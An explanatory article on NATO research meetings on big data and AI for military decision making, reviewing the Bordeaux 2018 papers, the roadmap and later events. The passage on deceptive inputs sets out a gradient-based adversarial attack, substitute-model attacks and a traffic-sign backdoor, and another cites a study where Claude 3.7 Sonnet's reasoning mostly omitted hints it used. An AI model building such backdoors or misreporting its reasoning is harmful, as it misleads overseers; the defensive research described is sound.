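# NATO research meetings on big data and AI for military decision making

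## How NATO's research organisation runs and publishes its meetings

NATO members and some partner countries pool defence research through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Since 2018 the STO has held meetings on big data and artificial intelligence (AI), where government scientists, officers, academics and companies present work on how software might help commanders decide. These include a specialists' meeting in Bordeaux in 2018 (IST-160), a workshop in Budapest in 2019 (IST-178) and a symposium in 2021 on hybrid military operations (IST-190). The STO's Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel, a committee of national experts, ran all three.

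Four terms recur in the papers. Big data means data sets too large, too varied or too fast-changing for ordinary databases and human analysts to handle. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Decision support is software that finds, sorts or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hybrid operations combine military force with means such as cyber attack, disinformation and economic pressure.

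### Who runs the STO, and who pays

The Science and Technology Board governs the NATO Science and Technology Organization. According to a 2026 job advertisement from the organisation, the Board reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. NATO lists three executive bodies below the Board: a maritime research centre in La Spezia, the Office of the Chief Scientist at NATO headquarters, and the Collaboration Support Office in Paris, which matters most for the meetings.

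The panels make the scientific choices. NATO created them in 1997, under the STO's predecessor, and according to Halldale's *NATO STO Bodies Hold landmark Business Meetings* each one meets twice a year to review recent work and decide on new activities. The nations and NATO's own staffs appoint the members. The Collaboration Support Office gives each panel an executive officer. The officer's duties, listed in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Notification of a “G17” Grade Vacancy* (2026), are to help the chair draw up the programme, manage the budget, organise the symposia and specialists' meetings, and oversee the preparation of publications for print.

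The STO does not give research grants, according to a letter about its activities that Vojenský technický ústav (2026), the Czech state defence research institute, circulated in August 2026. The letter comes from Pavel Zůna, who became director of the Collaboration Support Office in 2018 and so knows the arrangement from both the NATO and the Czech side. There is no fee for taking part, but nations cover their own costs except in rare cases. The Czech defence ministry may pay for selected academics to travel. NATO makes some exceptions for "Supported Nations", whose panel members can get contracts that allow them to attend.

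A paper on a meeting's agenda usually reports work that a national laboratory, a university or a company had already paid for, so the mix of topics reflects national budgets at least as much as any NATO plan. In its 2026 advertisement, the STO puts its network at more than 5,000 scientists and engineers in about 460 activities, while NATO's web page gives a figure of more than 6,000 for the active community.

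The committees have changed since the 2021 symposium. At that time there were six panels and one modelling and simulation group. The STO then added an eighth committee, for Technology and Science Incubation, which began work in 2025. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 NATO STO Highlights* ties the wider overhaul to a strategy for 2024–2030 that the Board approved in 2023. The larger change came on 1 July 2026, when, as Vojenský technický ústav reports, the STO reorganised the committees, gave most of them a new focus and dropped the word "panel". There are now nine:

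- Command, Control, Communication, Computing, Cyber and Information (C5I)
- Human Systems, Performance and Medicine
- Kinetic Effects
- Non-Kinetic Effects
- Modeling and Simulation
- Platform Systems and Technologies
- Sensing Technologies
- Systems, Analysis and Concepts
- Technology and Science Incubation

The IST Panel's work now falls under C5I, though its activities keep their IST numbers. The STO has also added Capability Coordination Groups to connect research results with the capabilities that armed forces need, according to Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*. Patrick Aufort, a French major general who had led France's Defence Innovation Agency, took over the Collaboration Support Office on the day of the reorganisation, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* (2026).

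### From a theme to a volume of papers

A meeting begins when someone, often a panel member or an existing research group, proposes a theme to the panel. They use a technical activity proposal, the standard form for any new STO activity. If the panel accepts it, a programme committee issues a call for papers, selects from the submitted abstracts and sorts them into sessions.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (2019) drafted the agenda for the Budapest workshop that September. Margaret Varga from Britain and Karel van den Bosch from the Netherlands were to introduce the workshop, and Michael Wunder, then chair of the IST Panel, was to give an hour-long keynote. Talks of twenty or thirty minutes each would follow, the first from NATO's communications agency and the next two from Canada's defence research agency. During the first coffee break, participants were to choose a topic for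 the breakout groups, where the main discussion would take place.

Most papers go through no further refereeing of the kind a journal would require. Instead, the STO publishes a technical evaluation report with the proceedings. The organisers appoint an evaluator, normally an experienced researcher in the field, who attends the sessions, reads the papers and writes an assessment of which contributions were strong, what the programme missed and what the panel should do next. Outsiders often find this report the most useful document in the proceedings, because the evaluator heard the discussions and can compare papers that do not mention one another. However, it is the judgement of one person, chosen by the body that ran the meeting, who has not rerun the experiments.

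### Meetings, and the groups that do the research

On paper, the three meeting formats differ in size, openness and purpose. A symposium is the largest and most open. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence tells its researchers that a symposium lasts three to four days, has more than 100 participants, charges no fee and requires only online registration. A specialists' meeting covers a narrower subject for people who already work on it. A workshop spends more time on discussion and is supposed to end with something agreed, such as a list of gaps.

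In practice, meetings don't always fit their labels. The specialists' meeting in Bordeaux drew about 300 people from roughly 20 countries, according to Corrie Poland's article for the US Air Force, *NATO focuses on big data and artificial intelligence*. That is well above the Turkish ministry's threshold for a symposium. The 2025 symposium on military communications lasted only two days.

Unlike meetings, which collect results obtained elsewhere, research task groups produce new ones. The same experts from several countries work together for about three years and then write a technical report. Much of the AI work now takes this form, according to the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, a list of current and planned IST activities. Groups running from 2024 to 2027 cover AI assurance and security, defence against adversarial attacks on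 machine learning (inputs that an opponent designs to make a model fail), and the use of AI to help allied forces work together. Two more, on explainable AI and on visual analytics, run from 2026 to 2029. There is also a lecture series, "AI Adoption for the Alliance", which teaches existing knowledge.

Many task groups grow out of an exploratory team, a short preparatory activity that sets the group's aims and scope. The Turkish list includes an exploratory team for 2025–2026 on how hostile states control information at home. By the time of the Czech letter, a task group with nearly the same title was due to start on 1 September 2026. The Czech list marks this group NATO Secret, so the public may never see more than its title.

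### Document numbers and access

In an STO number, the first letters identify the panel and the digits identify the activity, so IST-160 is activity 160 of the IST Panel. Two sets of letters mean a joint activity, such as IST-HFM-225, which belonged to the IST Panel and the Human Factors and Medicine Panel. A suffix may give the format, with RSY for a symposium, RSM for a specialists' meeting, RWS for a workshop and RTG for a research task group. The numbers of published volumes begin with "STO-MP" for meeting proceedings or "STO-TR" for a technical report. Individual papers are also numbered by their place in the programme. The Bordeaux paper *Lessons learned from initial exploitation of big data and AI* is S4-5 in STO-MP-IST-160 because it was the fifth paper of the fourth session.

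According to a caption in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2021 CPoW Report* (Collaborative Programme of Work), all unclassified STO scientific publications are on the STO website. "Unclassified" here does not simply mean public, because the access codes that Vojenský technický ústav reproduces separate UU (public release) from NU (NATO Unclassified). The three higher levels, Restricted, Confidential and Secret, require a security clearance, and only cleared organisations receive further details of activities at those levels.

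The Czech letter lists 24 new or recent activities under C5I that Czech experts could join. Five have the code for public release, sixteen are NATO Unclassified, and three are Restricted or Secret. An activity's code does not determine whether each of its documents is released, but the public can count on seeing documents from only a minority of these activities.

Anyone can read the papers from the 2018 Bordeaux meeting and the 2021 symposium online. But the STO restricted the proceedings of SET-262, another 2018 meeting, to NATO and approved recipients. SET-262 was a specialists' meeting on AI for sensor fusion (combining the output of several sensors into one picture), and the Sensors and Electronics Technology Panel was responsible for it.

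The open papers are therefore not a random sample of NATO's research. Sensor fusion is closely tied to targeting and to how military equipment actually performs, where one would expect both the most concrete results and the strongest reasons to withhold them. Surveys, concepts and demonstrations on public data are easier to release. Finding few field trials in the open papers does not show that few took place. The closed volumes are not necessarily impressive either, because papers are restricted for their sensitivity, regardless of their quality.

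The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* of August 2022 reviews the organisation's AI research from 2010 to 2021. One topic is human-machine teams, which were also the subject of the 2018 meeting HFM-300. The report attributes AI's poor grasp of context to a shortage of labelled military data. It recommends that AI used in these teams be explainable and that people and machines learn together. Its conclusions are general, so they are more useful for seeing what concerned the researchers than for judging whether a particular system worked.

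### The meetings from 2018 to 2026

After 2021 the IST Panel's open AI work moved into two recurring events. One is the International Conference on Military Communication and Information Systems (ICMCIS), which became a formal STO event in 2023 as IST-200 and has been the panel's annual symposium since. It covers subjects from radio networks to cyber defence, and AI is one of several. At the 2025 conference in Oeiras, Portugal, one contribution examined military uses of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about its possible military uses, assessed its answers critically, and then examined which of those uses a customer could build with Microsoft's commercial cloud. They concluded that summarising and generating text would directly help with many tasks. The researchers assessed only feasibility, and a model's account of its own uses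 is weak evidence, so the findings do not show how such tools would perform in a working headquarters.

The other event is a specialists' meeting on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *IST-HFM-225*, an entry in the research portal of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, records that it took place at Wachtberg, near Bonn, in March 2025. It was held again a year later, and the academy gives more detail about that second meeting in *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists’ Meeting on “Military Applications of Generative AI”*. It consisted of presentations and roundtable discussions, and the organisers wanted it to help start and coordinate new STO research. They planned to put the slides on the STO website afterwards. Slides are a less complete record than the full papers from Bordeaux, because they seldom describe the method in enough detail for a reader to check a result.

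| Meeting | Subject | Date and place | Format | Size and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-160 | Big data and AI for military decision making | 30 May–1 June 2018, Bordeaux | Specialists' meeting | About 300 people; papers online |
| SET-262 | AI for sensor fusion | 2018 | Specialists' meeting | Proceedings for NATO and approved recipients only |
| HFM-300 | Human-autonomy teaming | 2018 | Symposium | Proceedings under the number STO-MP-HFM-300 |
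| IST-178 | Big data challenges | 2019, Budapest | Workshop | Draft agenda online |
| IST-190 | AI for hybrid military operations | 2021 | Symposium | Papers online |
| IST-200 | ICMCIS 2023 | May 2023, Skopje | Symposium | Papers through the engineering society IEEE; evaluation report |
| IST-205 | ICMCIS 2024 | April 2024, Koblenz | Symposium | Papers through IEEE |
| IST-HFM-225 | Military applications of generative AI | 18–20 March 2025, Wachtberg | Specialists' meeting | Date, place and subject public |
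| IST-209 | ICMCIS 2025 | 13–14 May 2025, Oeiras | Symposium | Papers through IEEE |
| IST-238 | Military applications of generative AI | 24–26 March 2026, Wachtberg | Specialists' meeting | Slides planned for the STO website |
| IST-224 | ICMCIS 2026 | 2026 | Symposium | Annual IST symposium |

The Czech list includes three more events. IST-241, a specialists' meeting, will deal with weaknesses in military AI and how to address them. IST-239 is the 2027 edition of ICMCIS, and IST-254 continues the Wachtberg series under a longer title, "Military Applications of Generative and Agentic AI 2027". Agentic systems plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Two of the new task groups also focus on agentic AI, one for cyber defence in coalition networks and the other for agents that work together in coalition operations. Of the three events, only ICMCIS has the code for public release.

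## The 2018 Bordeaux meeting and its papers

The three-day specialists' meeting in Bordeaux brought together AI researchers, specialists in modelling and simulation, and people from military operations. Poland lists four topics: systems and operations, the interface between people and machines, security, and enabling technologies.

The French general Denis Mercier (2018) gave a speech to the participants, *How will artificial intelligence and disruptive technologies transform military operations and organizations?*, in which he traced the meeting to a request from the military side. Mercier led Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO's future forces. In 2017 the command told the STO what it needed from big data and AI, and the two signed a partnership in March 2018. Mercier credited Bernard Claverie and Hervé Le Guyader, of the École Nationale Supérieure de Cognitique, with initiating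 the meeting itself.

Much of the speech was about a soldier under fire who calls for support. Today the request goes to an operations centre, which orders artillery or an air strike. In Mercier's digital version, nearby aircraft, drones, vehicles and ships exchange data, confirm the target and offer options with different levels of risk. "A human still decides (if this is our choice)", Mercier added, though not necessarily in the operations centre.

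Mercier was more cautious about who would supply the data. An aircraft manufacturer had failed to explain a recurring engine problem until a contractor analysed data from the entire plane and traced it to a tail sensor, whose readings had stayed within accepted limits. The companies flying the aircraft had handed over their data. In NATO, the nations own most of the data and would first have to agree on rules for sharing it.

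Roberto Guerrero, the US Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for operational energy, led the senior leaders' panel on the last day. His office struggled to get enough accurate data on how much fuel aircraft used. The participants also discussed the law and ethics of AI in battle, how to combine human and autonomous decision support, and the danger of "poisoned" data, which an opponent has tampered with so that a system trained on it develops faults the opponent has chosen.

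The full programme and the technical evaluation report are hard to find publicly, so the individual papers are the best available record of the meeting.

### Where AI might fit into a decision

Thomas Killion, then NATO's Chief Scientist, said in an interview for Defence IQ's *Transforming ISR capabilities through AI, Machine Learning and Big Data* that the meeting focused on the OODA loop, a common military model of decision making in four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Killion expected AI to affect the whole loop but said that it had not had a major impact so far. Mercier, by contrast, had ended with a call to use the technology, which he said "already exists".

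In *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit of TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, use the same loop to identify seven roles AI might play. Four belong to the process as a whole: sensing, understanding the situation, generating plans, and learning when an assumption no longer holds. The other three describe how software might work with the person responsible for a step. It could advise like an expert, act as a "virtual team member" that questions the person's assumptions, or replace the person.

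They derived the roles from NATO's procedure for choosing targets. For example, if a commander wants to cut an opponent's income from oil, analysts have to identify the wells, refineries, pipelines and key people from imagery, intercepted signals and informants. Software could search this material and build a model of the oil system, then calculate how striking each part would affect the mission's goals over time. Later it could match weapons or non-lethal means to the targets, assign scarce forces, and help judge whether the operation had worked.

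Kerbusch and colleagues expected this to be faster and to find effective targets that an analyst would miss. They didn't build or test any of it, and a counterintuitive target may also result from a mistake in the model. They warned against building a system merely because it is possible, and said researchers still needed a general way to measure the value AI adds to a decision.

### Ships, mines and network intrusions

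*Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, covers what AI could already do, mostly by reviewing other researchers' experiments. It concentrates on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units, so nobody has to specify in advance which features of an image or signal matter.

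Their first application is ship surveillance. Coastal radar, patrols and ships' identification broadcasts produce far more tracks than operators can check by hand. Researchers build a statistical model of normal traffic and show operators the ships that depart from it, for example by crossing a sea lane, loitering or reporting a false ship type. An unusual track is not necessarily a threat, so the operator still has to investigate. Most of the methods treated each ship separately, and Svenmarck and colleagues wanted later ones to consider how ships interact. Also at Bordeaux, Dominik Filipiak and Milena Stróżyna presented a paper comparing traditional and big data methods for this task, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business's *Dominik Filipiak and Milena Stróżyna participated in the NATO conference in Bordeaux*.

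To detect mines, an underwater vehicle scans the seafloor with sonar that resolves details of a few centimetres. In one experiment, researchers placed dummy mines, other man-made objects and rocks on the seafloor at several sites. A deep network found more of the dummy mines than a traditional classifier and raised fewer false alarms. This is the most concrete result in the review, but it doesn't establish how well the network would perform with noise, blur, partly hidden mines and the full range of clutter on a real seabed.

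Intrusion detection, which looks for malicious activity on computer networks, had been less successful. Conventional systems compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks, so they miss new ones. Machine learning can flag traffic that looks abnormal, but despite many studies, few such systems were in operational use. Normal traffic varies enormously, errors can have serious consequences, and real traffic is often too sensitive to share. It is also difficult to verify that the "normal" training data contains no attacks.

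The Swedish researchers identified three obstacles to military AI from these cases: opaque models, inputs that an opponent alters to deceive the models, and too little training data. All three were still concerns in July 2025, when *AI in Military C2-Systems*, by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, listed explainability, cyber vulnerabilities and data quality among the challenges for command and control.

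### Opaque models

A network that steers a car can have several hundred thousand parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can print them out, but a commander can't tell from the list why a network produced a particular recommendation.

One remedy is to use a model that people can read. Svenmarck and colleagues give the example of a "Bayesian rule list", a series of if-then-else statements that each give a risk of stroke. It predicted strokes about as well as other machine learning methods. Such rules suit a patient record with a limited number of entries, but would be much harder to write for the pixels of a sonar image.

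The alternative is to keep the opaque model and explain its outputs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a slight change in each part of the input would change the output, and highlights the parts with the greatest effect. It can mislead, because it may highlight the hidden part of an object instead of the part in view. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this by working backwards from the output through each layer and dividing the credit for the result among the features present in the image.

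Another method tests an opaque model for bias. Researchers train one simple, readable model to imitate the opaque model's outputs and another to predict the actual outcomes, then look for differences between the two. This method showed that a system for predicting reoffending underestimated the risk for young offenders and white people and overestimated it for Native Americans and African Americans.

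The Swedish researchers also considered what makes an explanation useful. People usually want to know why they got one recommendation instead of another, and they want one or two causes, not all of them. Nobody had yet established what kinds of explanation military users needed.

Readable models for small, structured problems were available in 2018 and are still a good choice where they suit the problem. Language models can now give a fluent reason for almost any output, but the reason may be incomplete or wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. An officer who reads such an explanation can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it describes how the model reached its output.

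### Inputs altered to deceive

Svenmarck and colleagues took a photograph of a minivan, changed it so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and got an image recognition network to classify it as a Siberian husky. The method reverses the usual training calculation. In training, a program calculates how each parameter affects the network's error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that makes the error larger. In its simplest form:

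x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, L the error and ε the size of the step. The sign of the gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether to make each pixel brighter or darker. The Swedish team used a version that repeats the step several times.

The change works because many small effects add up. A simple classifier might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and add the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel moves the total by about 0.0001. Together they move it by 15, which could easily change the classification. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly over such small distances.

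This attack requires full access to the network, but others do not. An attacker can send inputs to a system, record its outputs and train a substitute network on them. Images altered to fool the substitute often fool the original too. The Swedish researchers feared that a camouflage pattern on the ground could fool a drone's object detector this way.

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone uses it. In an experiment with US traffic signs, researchers trained a network to misclassify a stop sign that had a particular sticker on it. Other developers might download and adapt such a network without knowing about this backdoor. When the researchers adapted theirs to Swedish signs, the sticker still greatly reduced its accuracy.

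The paper covers several defences. Adversarial training adds altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Defensive distillation trains one network normally, then trains a second on the first network's probabilities, such as 90% minivan and 8% truck, instead of on definite labels. This keeps the second network from fitting the training data too tightly. Other defences smooth the image or encode its pixels more coarsely to try to erase small alterations. Svenmarck and colleagues acknowledge that none of these solves the problem, especially against an attacker who knows the defence. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in 2016 with attacks designed for the purpose.

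No general defence against adversarial attacks exists, and new defences keep failing. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences for language models, most of which had performed almost perfectly in their developers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary images and works mainly against the kinds of alteration that the developers included in training.

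The Swedish researchers advised armed forces to limit outside access to their models and defences for the time being. This makes attacks harder, but an opponent who can observe a system's responses may still build a substitute, and secrecy does not protect against a backdoor already in a downloaded model. The policy is also awkward for an alliance whose members want to share their systems.

### Scarce training data

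Armed forces collect plenty of data, but mostly for debriefing and reconstructing events. The data often lacks the labels, quality or variety that machine learning requires. Svenmarck and colleagues propose three ways to train models when suitable data is limited.

Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on a large dataset, such as everyday photographs. Developers replace its last layer and train only that layer on their own examples, or they retrain the whole network, which takes more data. The benefit shrinks as the new task becomes less like the original one. The method also exposes developers to backdoors, since they often start with a model that a stranger put on the internet.

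A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. One produces fake data and the other learns to distinguish it from real data, so both improve. The fake data can then supplement a small set of labelled examples.

Simulation is the third source. A flight simulator can produce images of an aircraft in any setting, and each is correctly labelled because the operator chose the aircraft. Models trained on simulated images often do badly on real ones, so researchers were using generative networks to make the simulated images more realistic.

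Transfer learning has since succeeded on a scale that the 2018 paper did not anticipate. Developers now train large models on vast general collections, and for many tasks with ordinary text or photographs a user needs only a few labelled examples, or none. The shortage of labelled data largely remains for mine sonar, radar signals and classified reports, because little of this material is in the public data. It also largely remains for testing, because even where a general model works well, a military user needs realistic, labelled cases to find out how often it fails.

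### What NATO's own agency tried

The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's information technology, had begun applying big data and AI methods to its own files. *Lessons Learned from Initial Exploitation of Big Data and AI*, by Street, Lenk and colleagues, describes the engineering in more detail than the results.

The agency's management dashboards drew on finance, personnel and project systems. To avoid damaging live records, the agency copied data overnight from each system's backup into a staging area. Software then extracted the data, converted it to a common form and loaded it into databases on NATO's Restricted network, in tables that recorded every change. Analysts processed the data with KNIME, an open-source tool that requires little programming, and displayed it in Microsoft Power BI.

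Many problems could arise before any AI was involved. Two systems might use the same field name for different things, or an unannounced update might change a file format and cause a dashboard to show false figures. Data could move only to a network of higher classification.

The agency also tried its tools on several other tasks:

- finding duplicates among several hundred terabytes of files from ISAF, NATO's 13-year mission in Afghanistan
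- predicting security labels for documents that had never received one
- picking out "battlespace objects" in mission reports, using reports that analysts had already processed as examples
- looking for unusual user behaviour in a year of system logs, which might reveal an insider threat
- comparing the wording of NATO's strategy and policies on communications and command systems to find overlaps and gaps

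The agency compared several models for the security labels. A free random forest model, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did about as well as a patented algorithm on the same documents. Street and colleagues concluded that an experienced team often doesn't need proprietary software. A current language model could suggest labels with far fewer examples. But the right label can depend on where information came from, which may not be clear from the text.

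The agency also helped to study the "information environment", meaning the news, social media and other public information that affects support for NATO. *Using Data Analytics and Machine Learning to Assess NATO's Information Environment*, by Blunt, Riley and colleagues, reports that in 2018 NATO's communications staff still did this mostly by hand. The paper describes plans to add analytical tools to an existing system for reading open sources, commission a demonstration from industry, run experiments and collect users' requirements. An experiment during the exercise Trident Juncture was meant to test the concept with real data in real time, according to the Information Professionals Association's *Trident Juncture and the Information Environment*. NATO later turned to commercial suppliers for a more advanced system, according to ADS's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC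 to NATO*, which includes a supportive quotation from Chris Riley, who co-wrote the Bordeaux paper. The work was under way before the meeting, so its continuation doesn't show that the meeting influenced it.

Computing power limited what the agency could do. When each new record has to be compared with all earlier ones, the work grows with the square of the number of records, not "exponentially" as Street and colleagues write. Comparing every pair among n records takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 records and about four times as many, 1,999,000, for 2,000. If each extra record doubled the work, as it could under exponential growth, 30 records would take more than a billion steps.

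The difference matters because quadratic work can be reduced in practice. A program looking for duplicate files can calculate a short code, or hash, from each file's contents and compare only files whose hashes match. Different files occasionally produce the same hash, so the agency's researchers insist on a full comparison before declaring a match.

The researchers also write that a "correlation" of more than 70% with human assessment counts as very good in many of their applications, but they don't define the measure. If it means simple agreement, a system at 70% that labels 10,000 documents will differ from the human reviewers on 3,000 of them. Some of those may be the reviewers' mistakes, since, as the researchers point out, hardly anyone measures how well people agree with one another. An error could expose a secret if the label is too low, or keep a document from people who need it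 if the label is too high. *AI for Military Decision Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint an officer to document AI flaws and user mistakes. Disagreements like these would be a sensible place to start.

Street and colleagues concluded that machine learning should direct a decision maker's attention and leave the decision to the person, providing "decision support, but not decision making". That was reasonable at 70% accuracy, but low accuracy becomes a weaker reason as systems improve. A stronger reason is that someone must have the authority to overrule the system and must answer for the result, however accurate the system is. The STO took up this question in a report on meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real, informed authority over what an AI-enabled system does. The report came out on 14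 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

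## The research roadmap and the 2019 Budapest workshop

The STO made AI for decision making its pilot theme in 2017, before the Bordeaux meeting. That same year, Mercier's command told the researchers what it needed. After the meeting, the Science and Technology Board backed a roadmap of the research that NATO still lacked. The IST-173 team produced the roadmap between 2018 and 2020.

The team could build on proposals for research across panel boundaries that participants at Bordeaux had drafted, according to Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, the Chief Scientist's review. The participants had also concluded that AI gave good support only on narrow tasks, so a problem that mixed text, images and other data had to be split into parts. That advice is now dated, since current general models can take text and images together. The participants also warned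 that software had become too large and complex for anyone to verify formally. This warning still applies to large models, whose developers can test how they behave but cannot prove it.

### A quotation without a source

The roadmap report attributes a call for "AI and Big Data supremacy" to the 2018 NATO summit. Granak and colleagues repeat the phrase in a longer sentence about decision support, with the footnote "NATO summit 2018".

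NATO's leaders met in Brussels that July, about six weeks after the Bordeaux meeting. Their *Brussels Summit Declaration* (2018) has 79 paragraphs, none of which mentions AI, big data or supremacy. Its closest statements are promises to "foster innovation to maintain our technological edge" and to keep improving intelligence, planning and decision making. The leaders also issued a shorter text, the *Brussels Declaration on Transatlantic Security and Solidarity* (2018), which doesn't mention AI or big data either.

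The sentence may come from an unpublished summit paper. It could also be a research goal mistakenly linked to the summit, since its promise of "both operational effectiveness and cost effectiveness" sounds more like a programme plan than a communiqué. The published declarations do not support the claim that heads of government called for AI supremacy. The 2022 footnote adds little evidence, because it was written as part of a summary of the roadmap and its attribution may have been copied from there.

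### From a grand challenge to a research proposal

IST-173 was the first of these STO activities to use mission-oriented research, which starts from a result that somebody needs and works back to the studies that might produce it. The economist Mariana Mazzucato had recently recommended a similar approach to the European Commission. The team worked through six steps:

1. Choose a capability area, something that armed forces have to be able to do.
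2. Set a grand challenge, a broad long-term aim in that area.
3. Define a mission, a specific goal with a test of success.
4. Divide the mission into sub-missions.
5. Identify the research gaps that stand in the way of each sub-mission.
6. Write activity proposals to fill the gaps.

Circular reporting, one of the gaps the team named, illustrates how this works. Several reports look independent but all go back to one source. The capability area might be understanding a military situation, and the grand challenge might be making full use of the data that NATO and its members hold. A mission might be to give a headquarters a reliable assessment of a reported troop movement within an hour, and the test of success might be whether the stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. The gap would appear in one sub-mission, combining reports from different countries.

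An analyst might put the chance that a brigade has moved at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if the brigade has moved as if it hasn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%. Two more independent reports of the same quality would raise the odds to 64 to 9, or about 88%. But if the three reports come from allies who are all passing on the same intercepted call, the probability should stay at about 31%, and software that treats the reports as independent will wrongly show the commander 88%.

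Researchers lack a reliable way to trace reports to their origin, and the activity proposal would ask a panel to set up a group to build and test one. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because a translated or summarised report may share few words with the original. Language models have since made tracing harder, because anyone can now reword a claim hundreds of times with almost no effort. Countries are also reluctant to reveal their sources. They could attach a code to each source without naming it, but they would have to agree on the codes first.

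The test of success may be the most useful part of the method. Without one, a research group can work for three years, publish its report and count whatever it found as a success. The method is weaker at the start, where people choose the missions. A different team could have chosen different missions and found different gaps, so the roadmap is an organised expert judgement, not a measurement of what NATO lacked. The team also did not estimate the cost of introducing AI, but asked for that work to be done.

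### Seventy activities, then a hundred

The team counted about 70 STO activities on AI and big data at the end of 2018 and about 100 a year later. Few dealt with the strategic level, where governments and the most senior commanders make decisions, and none dealt with space.

An increase of more than 40% in a year shows that the panels wanted to work on AI, or at least to describe their work as AI. The count is a poor measure of research effort, because a three-day symposium counts as much as a three-year task group. Granak and colleagues also warn that STO activities use AI terms inconsistently because they have no approved common language. In its *Highlights* for 2020, NATO STO reported that almost half of its programmes concerned emerging technologies. Some of the growth could therefore come from new names for work that would have happened anyway.

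The survey's zero for space also needs careful interpretation, because it may partly reflect how people classified the work. NATO's leaders agreed only in July 2018 to develop a space policy, so it isn't surprising that little had started by the end of that year. But the STO did do research on space. Its *Collaborative Programme of Work and Budget for Year 2021* (2021) has separate tables for activities on space, AI, big data and autonomy, and the 2021 *Highlights* include SCI-311, an experiment in collecting and combining data to track what is happening in space.

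The shortage at the strategic level is easier to believe. Strategic decisions are rare and seldom resemble one another, which leaves a learning system few examples. They are also among the most sensitive decisions governments make, so a multinational research group would struggle to get records of them.

### What the team found missing

The team wanted NATO members to share labelled and validated data, computing power and evaluation results. Where real data is rare, researchers can use "data farming", which means running a simulation many times with different settings and collecting the results. Participants at Bordeaux had also suggested this. It can produce as much data as researchers need, but every example reflects the simulation's assumptions about how an opponent behaves. Granak and colleagues later added to the research agenda the more basic question of how much labelled data a given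 problem needs.

Other gaps concerned the quality of information. The team asked for software that could clean data automatically, assess how credible a source is, detect circular reporting, counter analysts' cognitive biases and identify the narratives that a stream of posts or articles promotes. Current language models can sort a large collection of posts by narrative, which was difficult in 2020. Assessing credibility remains harder, because the text of a report often contains nothing that shows whether it is true.

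Software may not reduce bias much either. An analyst who already expects an attack will tend to accept a tool that predicts one and look for faults in a tool that doesn't. The tool can also add its own bias if it was trained on past analysts' judgements.

More broadly, the team proposed pairing people with AI. Software can search far more material than a headquarters staff could read, while people understand the context and take responsibility for the decision. The team called for more research on how people and machines interact, for commanders to learn about AI's potential and drawbacks, and for more attention to its legal and ethical problems. It also wanted the roadmap to become part of military exercises, where officers could try the tools under some pressure.

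Granak and colleagues rely heavily on this pairing. They write that AI has "no current means to verify the output" and that a better understanding of human-machine interaction can ease the problem. It probably can, up to a point. A well-designed interface can show an officer which reports led to a recommendation, but an officer with no independent information and only a few minutes won't be able to tell whether those reports are wrong. Involving a person can also slow the reaction, as the participants at Bordeaux had recognised.

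### Fifty people in Budapest

The Budapest workshop took place in October 2019, while the roadmap was still in progress. It was much smaller than the Bordeaux meeting. The organisers capped attendance at 50, selected 15 papers and arranged them in four sessions with two keynotes. Wunder's keynote was titled "Big Data Challenges – Like War". Michael Street, who had described the NATO agency's early experiments at Bordeaux, was to speak on using machine learning to get value from large sets of exercise data. The next talk on the draft agenda, from Canada's defence research agency, presented a "living" roadmap for AI and big data in military decision making.

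The workshop was about the large volume of data from social media and the Internet of Things, the everyday devices and sensors connected to the internet. Its main conclusion was that decision makers needed AI to interpret this data but would find it hard to trust the results. One remedy was to show where each piece of information came from. A stricter one was to accept data only from a known repository, though this might exclude too much. That restriction would have been a serious handicap in early 2022, when phone videos posted by civilians helped analysts follow Russian forces around Ukraine.

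Participants in Budapest, like those at Bordeaux, worried about corrupted data, above all in the training of neural networks. It can be hard to trace a network's mistake to the false examples that caused it.

The evaluator also discussed confidence measures, which indicate how far a user can rely on a result. They are useful only if they are calibrated, so that about 80% of the results marked "80% confident" turn out to be correct. Developers can check this on test data, but the measures may become less accurate when conditions change. An opponent's false data can also distort the confidence figure along with the answer, a danger that participants at Bordeaux had pointed out. Calibration remains a problem in 2026, and models can still give wrong answers with high confidence on material unlike anything in their training.

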